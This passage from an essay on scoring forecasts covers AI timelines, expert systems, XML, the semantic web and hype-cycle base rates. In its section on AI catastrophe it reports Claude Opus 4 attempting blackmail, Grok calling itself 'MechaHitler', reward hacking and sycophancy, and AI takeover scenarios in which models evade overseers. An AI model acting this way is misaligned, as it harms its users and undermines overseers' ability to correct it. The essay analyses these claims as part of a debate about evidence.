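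The claim that AI lacks "real understanding" is even harder to test than the claim that it is "hitting a wall". When Wadhwa (2022) presented the five tasks in *Fortune*, the one about novels required AI to "show a real understanding of the material". A judge can mark answers about a plot right or wrong, but a sceptic can accept that every answer is right and still deny that the AI understands. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, according to which a program that follows formal rules lacks consciousness however well it behaves, so even perfectly human behaviour would not count against the argument. They suggest that someone who accepts it should expect an AI modelled on a human brain to *seem* conscious sooner than one built from algorithms. Searle might not accept this weaker prediction, but we could test it.

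The best defence of changing a test is that people have learned more about what it measured. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else. Anyone who had thought that only a general intelligence could play chess that well was right to drop chess as a test, but they should also admit they were wrong about chess and name the next test before AI passes it.

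In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or a narrow trick. He added that OpenAI had not published the failure rate or the procedure, which would help to tell the two apart. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had "no doubt" that some of the ideas in the 372 papers would have practical value if mathematicians came to understand them, but he gave no date. Of the two, Marcus, the sceptic, was the one who asked for something checkable.

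### Catastrophe without early signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training shapes an AI's preferences in ways nobody can predict, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. They conclude that AIs trained with anything like current methods will want things very different from what we want, and that once such AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their goals.

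In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is closer to theology than to science. (The three founded Mechanize, and they write that critics accuse the company of work that "will destroy the world".) They argue that a theory about how training works should have consequences for the models that exist now, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence.

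Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book fits whatever current models do. Millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained these models to seem friendly, so their friendliness shows little. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

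Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour by models as evidence. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which they attribute to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. They also reject the analogy between AI training and evolution. Evolution can only select genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They argue that this should make the results of training easier to predict.

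S.K., a pseudonymous critic who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, replies that some dangers have no reliable early sign. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. If friendly behaviour is almost as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the behaviour is weak evidence of safety. The comparison with a coworker's cookies is also poor. We trust the coworker because we know how rarely coworkers poison each other, and we have no such record for AIs that could overpower us.

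This is a good reply, but it limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim from bad behaviour. Suppose the theory of alien drives gave a 90% chance of incidents like MechaHitler by 2025, and its rival gave 60%. The incidents then favour the theory by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. A record without incidents would have favoured the rival by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1. If the incidents count as evidence for the theory, their absence would have counted as evidence against it.

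The critics can also explain away evidence against their view. S.K. cites GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a drive that does look alien. But a model trained on human writing will usually misbehave in ways that resemble *some* human, so Barnett and colleagues could call almost anything human unless they say beforehand what would count as alien. Under a repost of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

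Another reply is that the theory that AI will turn out fine is just as untestable as the theory that it will kill us, if both lead us to expect the same things until AI is able to overpower us. No earlier observation could then favour either one. One theory being unfalsifiable doesn't make the other true, so the two sides have to compare assumptions, models and starting odds instead.

Without a deadline, "AI will one day kill everyone" and its denial are not equally testable in strict logic, because a catastrophe would refute the denial but no number of safe years can refute the claim. This difference mostly disappears when people use probabilities, because anyone who gives catastrophe a real chance each year should become slightly less confident that it will ever happen after each safe year.

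The symmetry also depends on the two theories agreeing about the years before the catastrophe. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where it will be next month. Defenders of the warnings answer that the endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path, just as we can be sure that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing its moves. That's true, but we are sure because such programs have already beaten so many people. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1983 for a technological "Singularity". Fisher and Severini report that he considered its arrival more certain than the technical process behind it, which he called "not important". We should be equally cautious about a confident forecast of the end from either side if it gives us nothing to check on the way.

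Those who warned of catastrophe did make predictions that could have failed, but in an earlier dispute with people who doubted that AI would get far. Twenty years ago, Aaronson writes, most of his colleagues considered an AI takeover in their lifetimes a fantasy. Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that AI would become that capable, and Aaronson now thinks he was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. This should raise our trust in Yudkowsky relative to the doubters, but much less relative to Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AI to become very powerful and disagree with him about what goals it will have. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way.

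### The claim that society will always adapt in time

Barnett and colleagues make their own forecast that AI will become safer the way cars, planes and electricity did, because people will build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. They expect a period between powerless AIs and AIs that could take over the world, when many AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. During that period, they write, we will be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". If we turn this into the claim that society will *always* adapt in time, it fits the evidence as well as the warnings do.

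| Before AI could take over | Someone who expects catastrophe | Someone who expects adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Models behave well | They have learned to seem friendly | The fixes are working |
| Models misbehave and companies fix it | The fix hides the problem | The fixes are working |
| Models misbehave and companies fail to fix it | This is what we warned about | The next version will fix it |

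The middle row describes a real position. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as expecting that companies may well get AI-induced psychosis under control, through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". And if the next version can always bring the fix, only a disaster that leaves nobody to fix anything would refute the belief in adaptation.

Barnett and colleagues point out that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which is the best evidence for adaptation. But the warning was about AIs strong enough to resist correction, and GPT-5 was not. Developers also have to notice a problem before they can fix it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which S.K. refers to, a company improves its models one version at a time and misses the dangerous change because researchers can no longer read the models' reasoning.

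Believers in adaptation could make their claim testable by naming a problem and a date. Barnett and colleagues consider sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) among the most plausible sources of future risk. They could predict how often each will occur when the leading models of 2028 take a fixed set of tests, and accept a rate higher than predicted as evidence that fixes are not keeping up. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which of these problems they expect to persist despite the fixes. If the two predictions differ, the results will favour one side long before any AI can take over.

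### Questions for any speaker

- What would you have to see, and by what date, to say that you were wrong?
- Have you given a date for this before, and what did you change when it passed?
- Did you publish your test before or after AI passed it?
- If the news had gone the other way, would you have become less confident?
- Who disagrees with you, and what is the first thing you expect that they don't?
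- If there will be no sign until it is too late, what is your confidence based on?

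## Expert systems, XML and the semantic web: what was forecast and what happened

Most of the AI forecasts described so far have not reached their deadlines, but many forecasts about older technologies have, so we can check how they turned out. Expert systems, XML and the semantic web are good test cases because critics say they never did what was promised, yet companies still use technology descended from each.

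### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a Butler Cox consultancy report for managers, describes the two main parts as a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them.

1. If an applicant missed a loan payment in the past year, the applicant is high-risk.
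2. If a high-risk applicant asks for more than $10,000, a manager must decide.

A clerk enters that an applicant missed a payment in March and wants $15,000. The first rule applies, so the engine adds the fact that the applicant is high-risk. The second rule then applies, so the engine refers the application to a manager. It can list the rules that led to this result. If the bank raises its limit to $20,000, someone edits the second rule and leaves the rest of the program alone.

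Real systems could have thousands of rules. One of the best known, XCON, checked customers' orders for computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik reported in *Expert Systems* (1986) that it handled over 97% of orders for the company's VAX-11 machines. It had taken more than 50 person-years after the prototype and had grown to about 3,500 rules. Before the project succeeded, Digital almost cancelled it three times, because people had expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes.

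Analysts expected a large industry to follow. Laws's *IRD Report* (1983) reported a forecast by the research firm International Resource Development that yearly AI revenue would grow from $70 million to $8 billion within ten years. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) forecast that spending on AI software and services would reach $885 million by 1990, including $455 million on expert systems applications. Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, cites 1986 forecasts for the 1990 market ranging from $2 billion (the magazine Financial World) to $12 billion (the consultancy Arthur D. Little). Actual revenue was about $400 million. Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) also mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be roughly a tenth of that size.

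The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) estimated the world market in 1993 at about $900 million. Only a third of that was sales by AI vendors, and most of the rest was systems that companies and the military built for themselves.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Later estimate | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983 | $8 billion by 1993 | $900 million, or $300 million in vendors' sales | 9, or 27 |
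| INPUT, 1985 | $885 million by 1990 | About $400 million | 2 |
| Financial World, 1986 | $2 billion by 1990 | About $400 million | 5 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986 | $12 billion by 1990 | About $400 million | 30 |

All four forecasts gave a size and a date, so people could score them, but only roughly, because analysts disagreed about how big the market already was. Even after 1986 was over, Butler Cox found estimates of that year's American spending on expert systems that ranged from $400 million to $1 billion. Arthur D. Little's forecast was wrong whichever estimate of the market is used. INPUT's was off by a factor of about two, but analysts' estimates differed by at least that much, so it is hard to say how badly it did.

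The chemical company Du Pont avoided this problem by forecasting something it could count. Time's *Technology* reported that Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. Anyone with access to the company's records could have checked whether the forecast came true.

A market can also fall far short of a forecast and still grow quickly. If the figures for 1983 and 1993 are comparable, the AI market grew about thirteenfold in ten years, or 29% a year. International Resource Development had forecast more than hundredfold growth.

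### The second wave

By 1988 many of the companies selling expert systems were losing money. The research firm Ovum responded with *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), which argued that a "second wave" was beginning and that the industry would grow by over 30% a year well into the 1990s. It was unusual for a forecast of delayed success to include a number. The report also described the pessimists' view that ordinary software would absorb whatever was useful and expert systems would never become a major tool of their own.

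At 30% a year, a market grows to 3.7 times its size in five years. The Department of Commerce reported that AI vendors' revenues "more than doubled" between 1988 and 1993, which suggests slower growth than that. These revenues cover all AI, so they don't quite refute a forecast about expert systems, but they make it look too high. Four leading vendors lost a combined $106 million over six years. The Department also found that AI had to some extent "lost identity as a distinct product" because companies were building it into larger software packages, much as the pessimists had expected.

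Forecasts without numbers fared better, at least when the forecasters graded them. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) reviewed a trade newsletter's own eleven predictions for 1989 and counted eight right, one mostly right and two wrong, but admitted that they had been "pretty general". It counted as right a prediction that general-purpose tools written in the programming language Lisp would "all but disappear". The newsletter estimated that vendors sold about 970 of these tools that year, up from 900 the year before, though it had added two products to the category. Its sales forecasts were too high. It had expected vendors to sell 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 tools for mainframe computers, but now estimated that they had sold 4,500 and 237. It also said that the "AI winter", a slump in money and interest, was over.

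### What became of the systems

Sales figures don't show whether the systems were useful to the companies that bought them. To find out, Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, located an important subset of them through a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each. Over the five years to 1992, most fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

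Because the catalogue dates from 1987, it still lists the systems that later failed. This reduces survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many with impressive benefits, but it is more exposed to this bias because it searched publications, and few people write an article about a system their company has dropped. Even Gill's figure of a third may be too high, since companies were more likely to have a system catalogued if they were proud of it. To judge whether a third is low, we would also need to know what share of ordinary business programs from 1987 were still thriving in 1992.

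Gill found that the main causes of failure were managerial, and generally not technical performance or cost. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from building it to maintaining it, or priorities changed. *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, instead lists technical causes, such as the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a large collection of rules. The two explanations overlap, because if only one developer understands how 3,000 rules interact, that developer's departure is both a managerial and a technical problem. Even XCON, which was worth its cost, was expensive to maintain.

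Phillips adds that vendors often sold tools for building expert systems to customers who lacked the expertise to build them, and that many vendors bet on specialised computers just as ordinary PCs were catching up. Tests of whether the technology worked would not have revealed either problem, so a forecaster who relied on such tests would have been too optimistic.

### Late successes

Some of these forecasts look better if we ignore their deadlines. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* reports that the research firm BCC valued the AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002, counting decision support systems, neural networks and software agents as well as expert systems. By that definition, the market did reach the $8 billion that International Resource Development had expected by 1993, up to nine years late.

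A longer wait would not have rescued everyone. In January 1986 Associated Press (1986) reported an estimate by Arthur D. Little that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005, whereas BCC expected a market of about $21 billion in 2007. Arthur D. Little also expected machines with electronic brains in almost every car, home and office. A generous judge could accept that part, because the Department of Commerce had already counted fuzzy logic as AI and found it in anti-lock brakes and washing machines. (Fuzzy logic lets a controller work with degrees, such as "fairly dirty", instead of only yes or no.)

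The best argument for patience with undated forecasts comes from neural networks, which were supposed to replace expert systems. In the early 1990s Tech Monitor called knowledge-based systems one of the biggest disappointments of the 1980s. The same article reported a forecast that the market for neural networks and fuzzy logic would grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion by 1998. To stay on course, the market had to pass $800 million in 1993, but the Department of Commerce's figures imply that it reached $450 million at most. Yet neural networks are the basis of today's leading AI models. Someone who had believed in them and refused to name a date would have been right eventually, but until then could not have been distinguished from someone who believed in expert systems in the same way.

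### XML

XML, the Extensible Markup Language, is a way of writing structured data as text, with labels called tags around each piece. A bookshop might write a price as `<price>20</price>` and place it inside a `<book>` element along with the title and author. Elements inside other elements form a tree, which any program that follows the standard can read, whatever computer it runs on.

Many people concluded that any two programs would now be able to exchange data. *XML Fever*, an article from around the format's tenth anniversary in 2008, calls this a belief in "almost magical universal interoperability" and treats it as a disease with many strains. One strain is the idea that tags carry meaning. To a program, the tag `<price>` is only a label, even though people who see it think they know what it means. If one shop includes tax in its prices and another doesn't, both can write correct XML,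 but a program that compares their prices will get the wrong answer. The shops first have to agree on what `<price>` means, and XML doesn't make that any easier.

In November 2004, the research firm ZapThink estimated that XML would grow from about 15% of traffic on corporate networks that year to just under 48% by 2008, according to Network Computing's *Survey* (2004). The forecast includes an event, a size and a deadline, but there seems to be no public measurement of XML's share in 2008 to score it against.

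It is unclear what someone would have measured. They could have counted messages or bytes, and counting bytes would have given XML a larger share because it is a verbose format. They could not have seen the format of encrypted traffic. They would also have had to decide whether to count office documents, because a modern Word file is a compressed folder of XML, though an employee who emails one may not know it. Each choice could have changed the answer by many percentage points.

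The starting figure was also unstable. Six months earlier, ZapThink had expected XML to grow from just over 3% of network traffic in 2003 to 25% by 2006 (Cooney, 2004, *Accelerating XML*). At that rate, the share would roughly double every year and reach about 6% in 2004, but by November ZapThink's estimate for 2004 was 15%. Either XML was spreading much faster than expected, or ZapThink had changed its method or its definition of traffic. ZapThink expected the share to multiply by about 3.2 between 2004 and 2008, which would take 15% to 48% but 6% only to about 19%.

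In 2026, office documents and e-books depend on XML, as do many legislatures, aircraft manuals and scholarly publishers. More than a dozen countries use UBL, an XML vocabulary for business documents such as invoices, for public procurement. But few new applications rely on XML, and developers prefer JSON, a lighter text format, for most data that programs send each other over the web. XML helped to establish two ideas that JSON inherited: that a data format can be independent of any particular computer or programming language, and that it should handle every alphabet.

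XML's defenders can also dispute what it was meant to do. In *The World Wide Success That Is XML* (2018), Liam Quin of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, wrote that the designers had not been trying to make "a format for interchange of data" but wanted a standard way to share documents on the web. If that was the goal, XML did not fail by losing data exchange to JSON. This is a fair defence of the designers, but not of anyone who promised universal data exchange.

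### The semantic web

The semantic web was an attempt to supply the meaning that XML lacks. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted its pages to contain data that programs could interpret, alongside the text that people read. The main standard, RDF (Resource Description Framework), divides information into short statements that each link two things by a relation. One site might publish that a café is in Lisbon, and another that Lisbon is in Portugal. A program can infer that the café is in Portugal if both sites use the same identifier for Lisbon and the program has a rule that anything in a city is also in that city's country.

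Berners-Lee and his co-authors wrote in 2001 of a web in which "software agents roaming from page to page can readily carry out sophisticated tasks", according to Pew Research Center's *The Fate of the Semantic Web*. For that report, Pew and Elon University asked 895 experts and other internet users in 2010 to rate the semantic web's chances by choosing between two statements about 2020.

- 47% chose the statement that the semantic web would "not be as fully effective as its creators hoped" and that average users would not have noticed much difference.
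- 41% chose the statement that it would be "achieved to a significant degree" by then, with a clear effect on average users.
- 12% did not choose.

Each statement makes two claims, one about the technology and one about its users. Some outcomes therefore fit both statements and others fit neither, even though the statements look like opposites and 2020 is a clear deadline.

| Situation in 2020 | First statement (fell short) | Second statement (achieved) |
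|---|---|---|
| The full vision works and users notice | False | True |
| Part of it works and improves searches, but users don't notice the change | True | Arguably true |
| Little of it works, but users notice a few new features | False | False |
| Nothing comes of it | True | False |

The second row is closest to what happened. In 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a large store of facts about people, places and things and the connections between them, which it uses to answer searches directly. *Semantic Web*, a talk by Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article with Berners-Lee, presents the Knowledge Graph as part of the reality that followed the vision. Many websites also add machine-readable labels from a shared vocabulary, schema.org, so that search engines can show richer results. As 2017 approached, the trade publication DATAVERSITY reported this use and a financial one, and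 noted that people were using the term "semantic web" less.

Whether these count depends on which part of the vision we check. Google owns its Knowledge Graph, while Berners-Lee had imagined an open web whose pages carried their own data. According to the encyclopedia article *Semantic web*, Berners-Lee and colleagues admitted in 2006 that the idea was "largely unrealized", and in 2013 about 4 million of 250 million web domains (1.6%) had semantic markup, though this count gives a blog the same weight as a major retailer. Publishers had little incentive to add markup, and dishonest ones could gain by adding false labels. InformationWeek's *Semantic Web Business*, by a long-standing sceptic, called the vision unachievable and said the business was going "pretty much nowhere".

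If a language model can read ordinary web pages and carry out a complicated task for its user, the user gets what the 2001 article described without publishers adding any RDF statements. The article's forecast about users would then have come true even though its forecast about the web failed.

Even with a clear outcome, the survey would be hard to score, because respondents did not say how sure they were. The 47% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If everyone had thought failure slightly more likely than success, everyone could have chosen the first statement. Pew warned that the sample was self-selected and that the results did not represent experts in general. It had designed the pairs to provoke written explanations, which they did well enough, and it told participants that some choices might be impossible.

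### What "never delivered" means

People who disagree about whether these technologies succeeded often agree on the facts but use different criteria. A strict criterion is that the technology did what its promoters forecast, on the scale and by the date they gave. A more lenient one is that people still use it, or something directly descended from it, for work that matters.

| Technology | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
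|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Failed: the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion forecast | Delivered: banks and insurers use business rules engines, which keep rules separate from the rest of a program |
| XML | Failed as a universal format for exchanging data; ZapThink's 48% is unresolved | Delivered: office documents, e-books and official invoices use it |
| Semantic web | Failed: no web of machine-readable pages for software agents had arrived by 2020 | Delivered: search engines use knowledge graphs and schema.org labels |

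Whether a technology meets the strict criterion depends as much on its promoters' forecasts as on the technology itself, so one whose promoters exaggerate will fail even if it becomes quite useful. The same expert system sales fell short of INPUT's forecast by a factor of two and of Arthur D. Little's by a factor of thirty.

The lenient criterion has the opposite fault, because almost every technology meets it. Even fax machines do, since some hospitals still use them. If "AI will be huge" only means that people will go on using AI for work that matters, it has already come true, and so have similar claims about expert systems, XML and the semantic web. These three are also famous for having disappointed people, so we can't use them to estimate how often hyped technologies recover.

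A more useful criterion, which some forecasts would pass and others fail, could be whether a technology reached half the forecast size within twice the forecast time. INPUT's forecast probably passes, since AI revenue was already about $400 million in 1990 and needed to reach only $443 million by 1995. Arthur D. Little's forecast for 1990 fails, because the market needed to reach $6 billion by 1994 and the whole market was worth about $900 million in 1993. International Resource Development's forecast passes only if we accept BCC's broad definition of AI. ZapThink's forecast would have needed 24% of corporate traffic by 2012, and we can score it only if someone measured that share. We can't apply the criterion to the Pew and Elon statements, because "a significant degree" is not a quantity we can halve.

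## Estimating how often hyped technologies recover

People who expect AI to disappoint and then recover often cite electricity and the internet, while people who doubt it will recover cite expert systems or the semantic web. Both sides can keep adding accurate examples without learning how often technologies recover. They need a base rate, which depends heavily on how they choose the cases and what they count as a recovery.

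### How to count

1. Take the list from a source published before anyone knew the outcomes, and keep every entry.
2. Define recovery, including a deadline, before looking anything up.
3. Trace every entry. If a name has vanished, find out whether the technology died or lives on under another name. Count the untraceable ones separately.
4. Calculate the share under each reasonable definition and report all of the results.

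An invented example shows why the first step matters. Suppose a magazine named 20 hyped technologies in 2005, and all 20 had disappointed their backers by 2010. By 2025, 5 were in wide use, 4 had a small but steady market and 11 were gone. Working from memory, someone who believes such technologies recover lists all 5 successes, 1 of the small markets and 1 failure, while a sceptic lists 6 failures and 1 success.

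| Source of the cases | Wide use | Small market | Gone | Recovered, if only wide use counts | Recovered, if a small market also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The magazine's full list | 5 | 4 | 11 | 25% | 45% |
| The believer's memory | 5 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 86% |
| The sceptic's memory | 1 | 0 | 6 | 14% | 14% |

The believer's memories are accurate, but the estimate is too high because it leaves out 10 of the 11 dead technologies, which is survivorship bias. The sceptic makes the opposite mistake by relying on an equally selective list of famous failures. Asking more people wouldn't help much, since most of them will have forgotten the same technologies.

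Even with the full list, the rate is 25% or 45% depending on whether a small market counts as success. If 2 of the 5 successes under the stricter definition only took off after 2020, a fifteen-year deadline lowers the 25% to 15%. Someone who chose the definition after seeing these numbers could pick the rate that best supported their view.

### What Gartner's charts can tell us

Gartner has published its hype cycle every year since 1995, so its charts provide lists of hyped technologies written at the time. The investor Michael Mullany looked for a study of how those technologies had turned out, found nothing useful and did his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the 1995 chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, "emergent computing" disappeared from public view, and speech recognition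 looked almost ready but took decades longer to mature. Mullany came to believe that the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that we think it does because we remember the survivors.

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It reported two estimates:

- Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through the whole cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption.
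- Of the technologies that fell into the trough of disillusionment, six in ten did not rise again.

The first figure, 20%, is the share of all technologies that fell into the trough and recovered. The share that succeeded is higher, though the article doesn't give the exact share. If four in ten technologies recover from the trough, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half must have entered it, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other half includes technologies that spread without a slump. The Economist's examples are cloud computing and social media, and it thought solar power was going the same way. For someone who already believes that AI is in the trough, the relevant figure is the 40% that recovered.

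That 40% is a rough estimate. The article doesn't list the technologies or give a threshold for widespread adoption. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it was hard to say much definitively from "vibe-based data". The estimate also depends on when the count ends. According to The Economist, AI went through decades of booms and winters without reaching the last stage of the cycle, and research interest in it was still declining as late as 2020. Someone who stopped counting that year could reasonably have put AI among the technologies that hadn't recovered.

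Gartner's analysts also choose which technologies to chart, based on what they think will matter to clients, and they have admitted to underestimating the smartphone. Leaving out a success like that makes recovery or adoption look rarer than it is, while leaving out obscure technologies that failed before any client asked about them makes it look more common. We don't know which effect is larger.

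It is also hard to tell from the charts what happened to a technology. According to one analyst, Gartner now removes technologies after three years at most to make room for new ones, so a technology can vanish from the chart while it is doing well. Another said that analysts never move a technology backwards along the curve because that would mean admitting a mistake, although in 2024 Gartner did move two kinds of AI service backwards. A careful count would take only the names of technologies from Gartner and use other data, such as sales or number of users, to measure what became of them.

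Researchers who compared the model with evidence found problems with it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found results that did not match its reports. A literature review by Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, found flaws in the method and in how Gartner gathers information, but also some benefits in the model. These results show that a technology's place on Gartner's curve is poor evidence that it will recover, though they don't show that recovery is rare.

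Gartner is more cautious than many people who cite the curve. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker explains that a technology eventually "might actually reach" the plateau. Since success is not certain on this account, a believer who cites the cycle still has to say how likely it is.

### How often dated forecasts came true

Another approach is to collect old forecasts that included dates and check whether they came true. This measures something slightly different, because the technologies may not have gone through a boom or a slump. But the forecasts have deadlines, so "not yet" can count as a miss.

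The best-known collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, so one that half the experts rated "Okay" and half "Not Yet" would average 2.5 and fail. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

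About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best scores to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They agreed most about forecasts with a clear meaning and disagreed about ones such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe almost any new exercise product or class.

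Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which they thought only that most of the list had a good chance. The book's shorter list of "less likely" innovations counts against that reading. The book describes these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83%, so the main list should have been above that. If so, a result of 45% means Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. We can't tell whether they knew more than their contemporaries, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations.

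The 45% average also combines fields with very different accuracy. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was getting steadily better and cheaper. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but they could not determine why from their data.

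Mullins, who co-wrote that study, later checked a larger set of 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered subjects from population to space technology. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, so an event in 1995 came too early and counted as a miss. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

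Mullins could check 128 technology forecasts, of which 47 (37%) succeeded. If the forecasts were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would be about eight percentage points either way. But they came from only 12 documents, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Mullins rejected only 8 forecasts, about 1%, as impossible to assess, but could verify 435 of the remaining 761. Of those 435, 152 succeeded, so the overall success rate depends heavily on the 326 that Mullins could not verify.

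| Treatment of the 326 unverified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 152/435 = 35% |
| Count them all as failures | 152/761 = 20% |
| Count them all as successes | 478/761 = 63% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% is only right if the unverified forecasts succeeded about as often as the verified ones. The 1% is also a poor guide to how vague forecasts usually are. The documents were picked partly for their rigour, yet 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. One of them, from 1964, predicted that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon a soldier could carry. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the checkers suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

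Two other findings are less informative than they look. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for forecasts from experts, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so this is mainly evidence about that report. Fye and colleagues did find the same advantage for numerical methods in their own data. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as forecasts for 10 years, partly because the allowed error is 30% of the forecast's length, which is 3 years either way for a 10-year forecast and 9 for a 30-year one.

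Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters predicted events too early as often as too late. However, Mullins measured the error as the gap between the forecast date and the actual date, and an event that never happened has no actual date. The calculation therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, which is survivorship bias again, so the result doesn't rule out a tendency to expect new technologies too soon.

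Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn much of value from such exercises. Most of the old forecasters had not said how confident they were, and without a simple forecast for comparison, nobody can tell whether a correct prediction was difficult or obvious. Open Philanthropy also cites a 1964 forecast that Mullins's checkers had to assess, which said that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, and so might a program that can only pass IQ tests.

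### Picks and flops

Each year *MIT Technology Review* names what it considers breakthrough technologies. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017), a critic of technology hype, found that only four of the magazine's picks had sales of more than $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not picked also had large markets. The magazine made its lists in advance, which protects the study from selective memory. Counting the eight shows what the magazine missed as well as what it got wrong.

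Sales are easier to check than "impact", but they favour some kinds of success. A cheap vaccine could save many lives without earning $10 billion a year, and a recent pick has had little time to grow. The threshold is also too low to test whether AI will be "huge". By BCC's broad definition, the AI market had passed it in 2002, when few people thought AI had transformed anything.

Funk is less careful about selection in later work. In *What's Behind Technological Hype*, Funk (2019) cites a 2001 forecast by the US National Science Foundation that the nanotechnology market would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and compares it with a market of far less than $5 billion for graphene and carbon nanotubes. The forecast was probably much too high, but the comparison overstates the error because these two materials are only part of nanotechnology.

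Funk chose the article's other examples to support an argument about hype. They include nuclear fusion, ride-sharing, solar cells, electric vehicles and AI, and several now look less like failures. Five years later, The Economist cited solar power as a technology that was spreading without a bust. Electric vehicles were also selling well by 2022. These facts don't refute the whole article, because Funk's complaint was partly about profits and costs, and a technology can spread while its makers lose money. But anyone who used the article as a list of failures would have got the base rate wrong.

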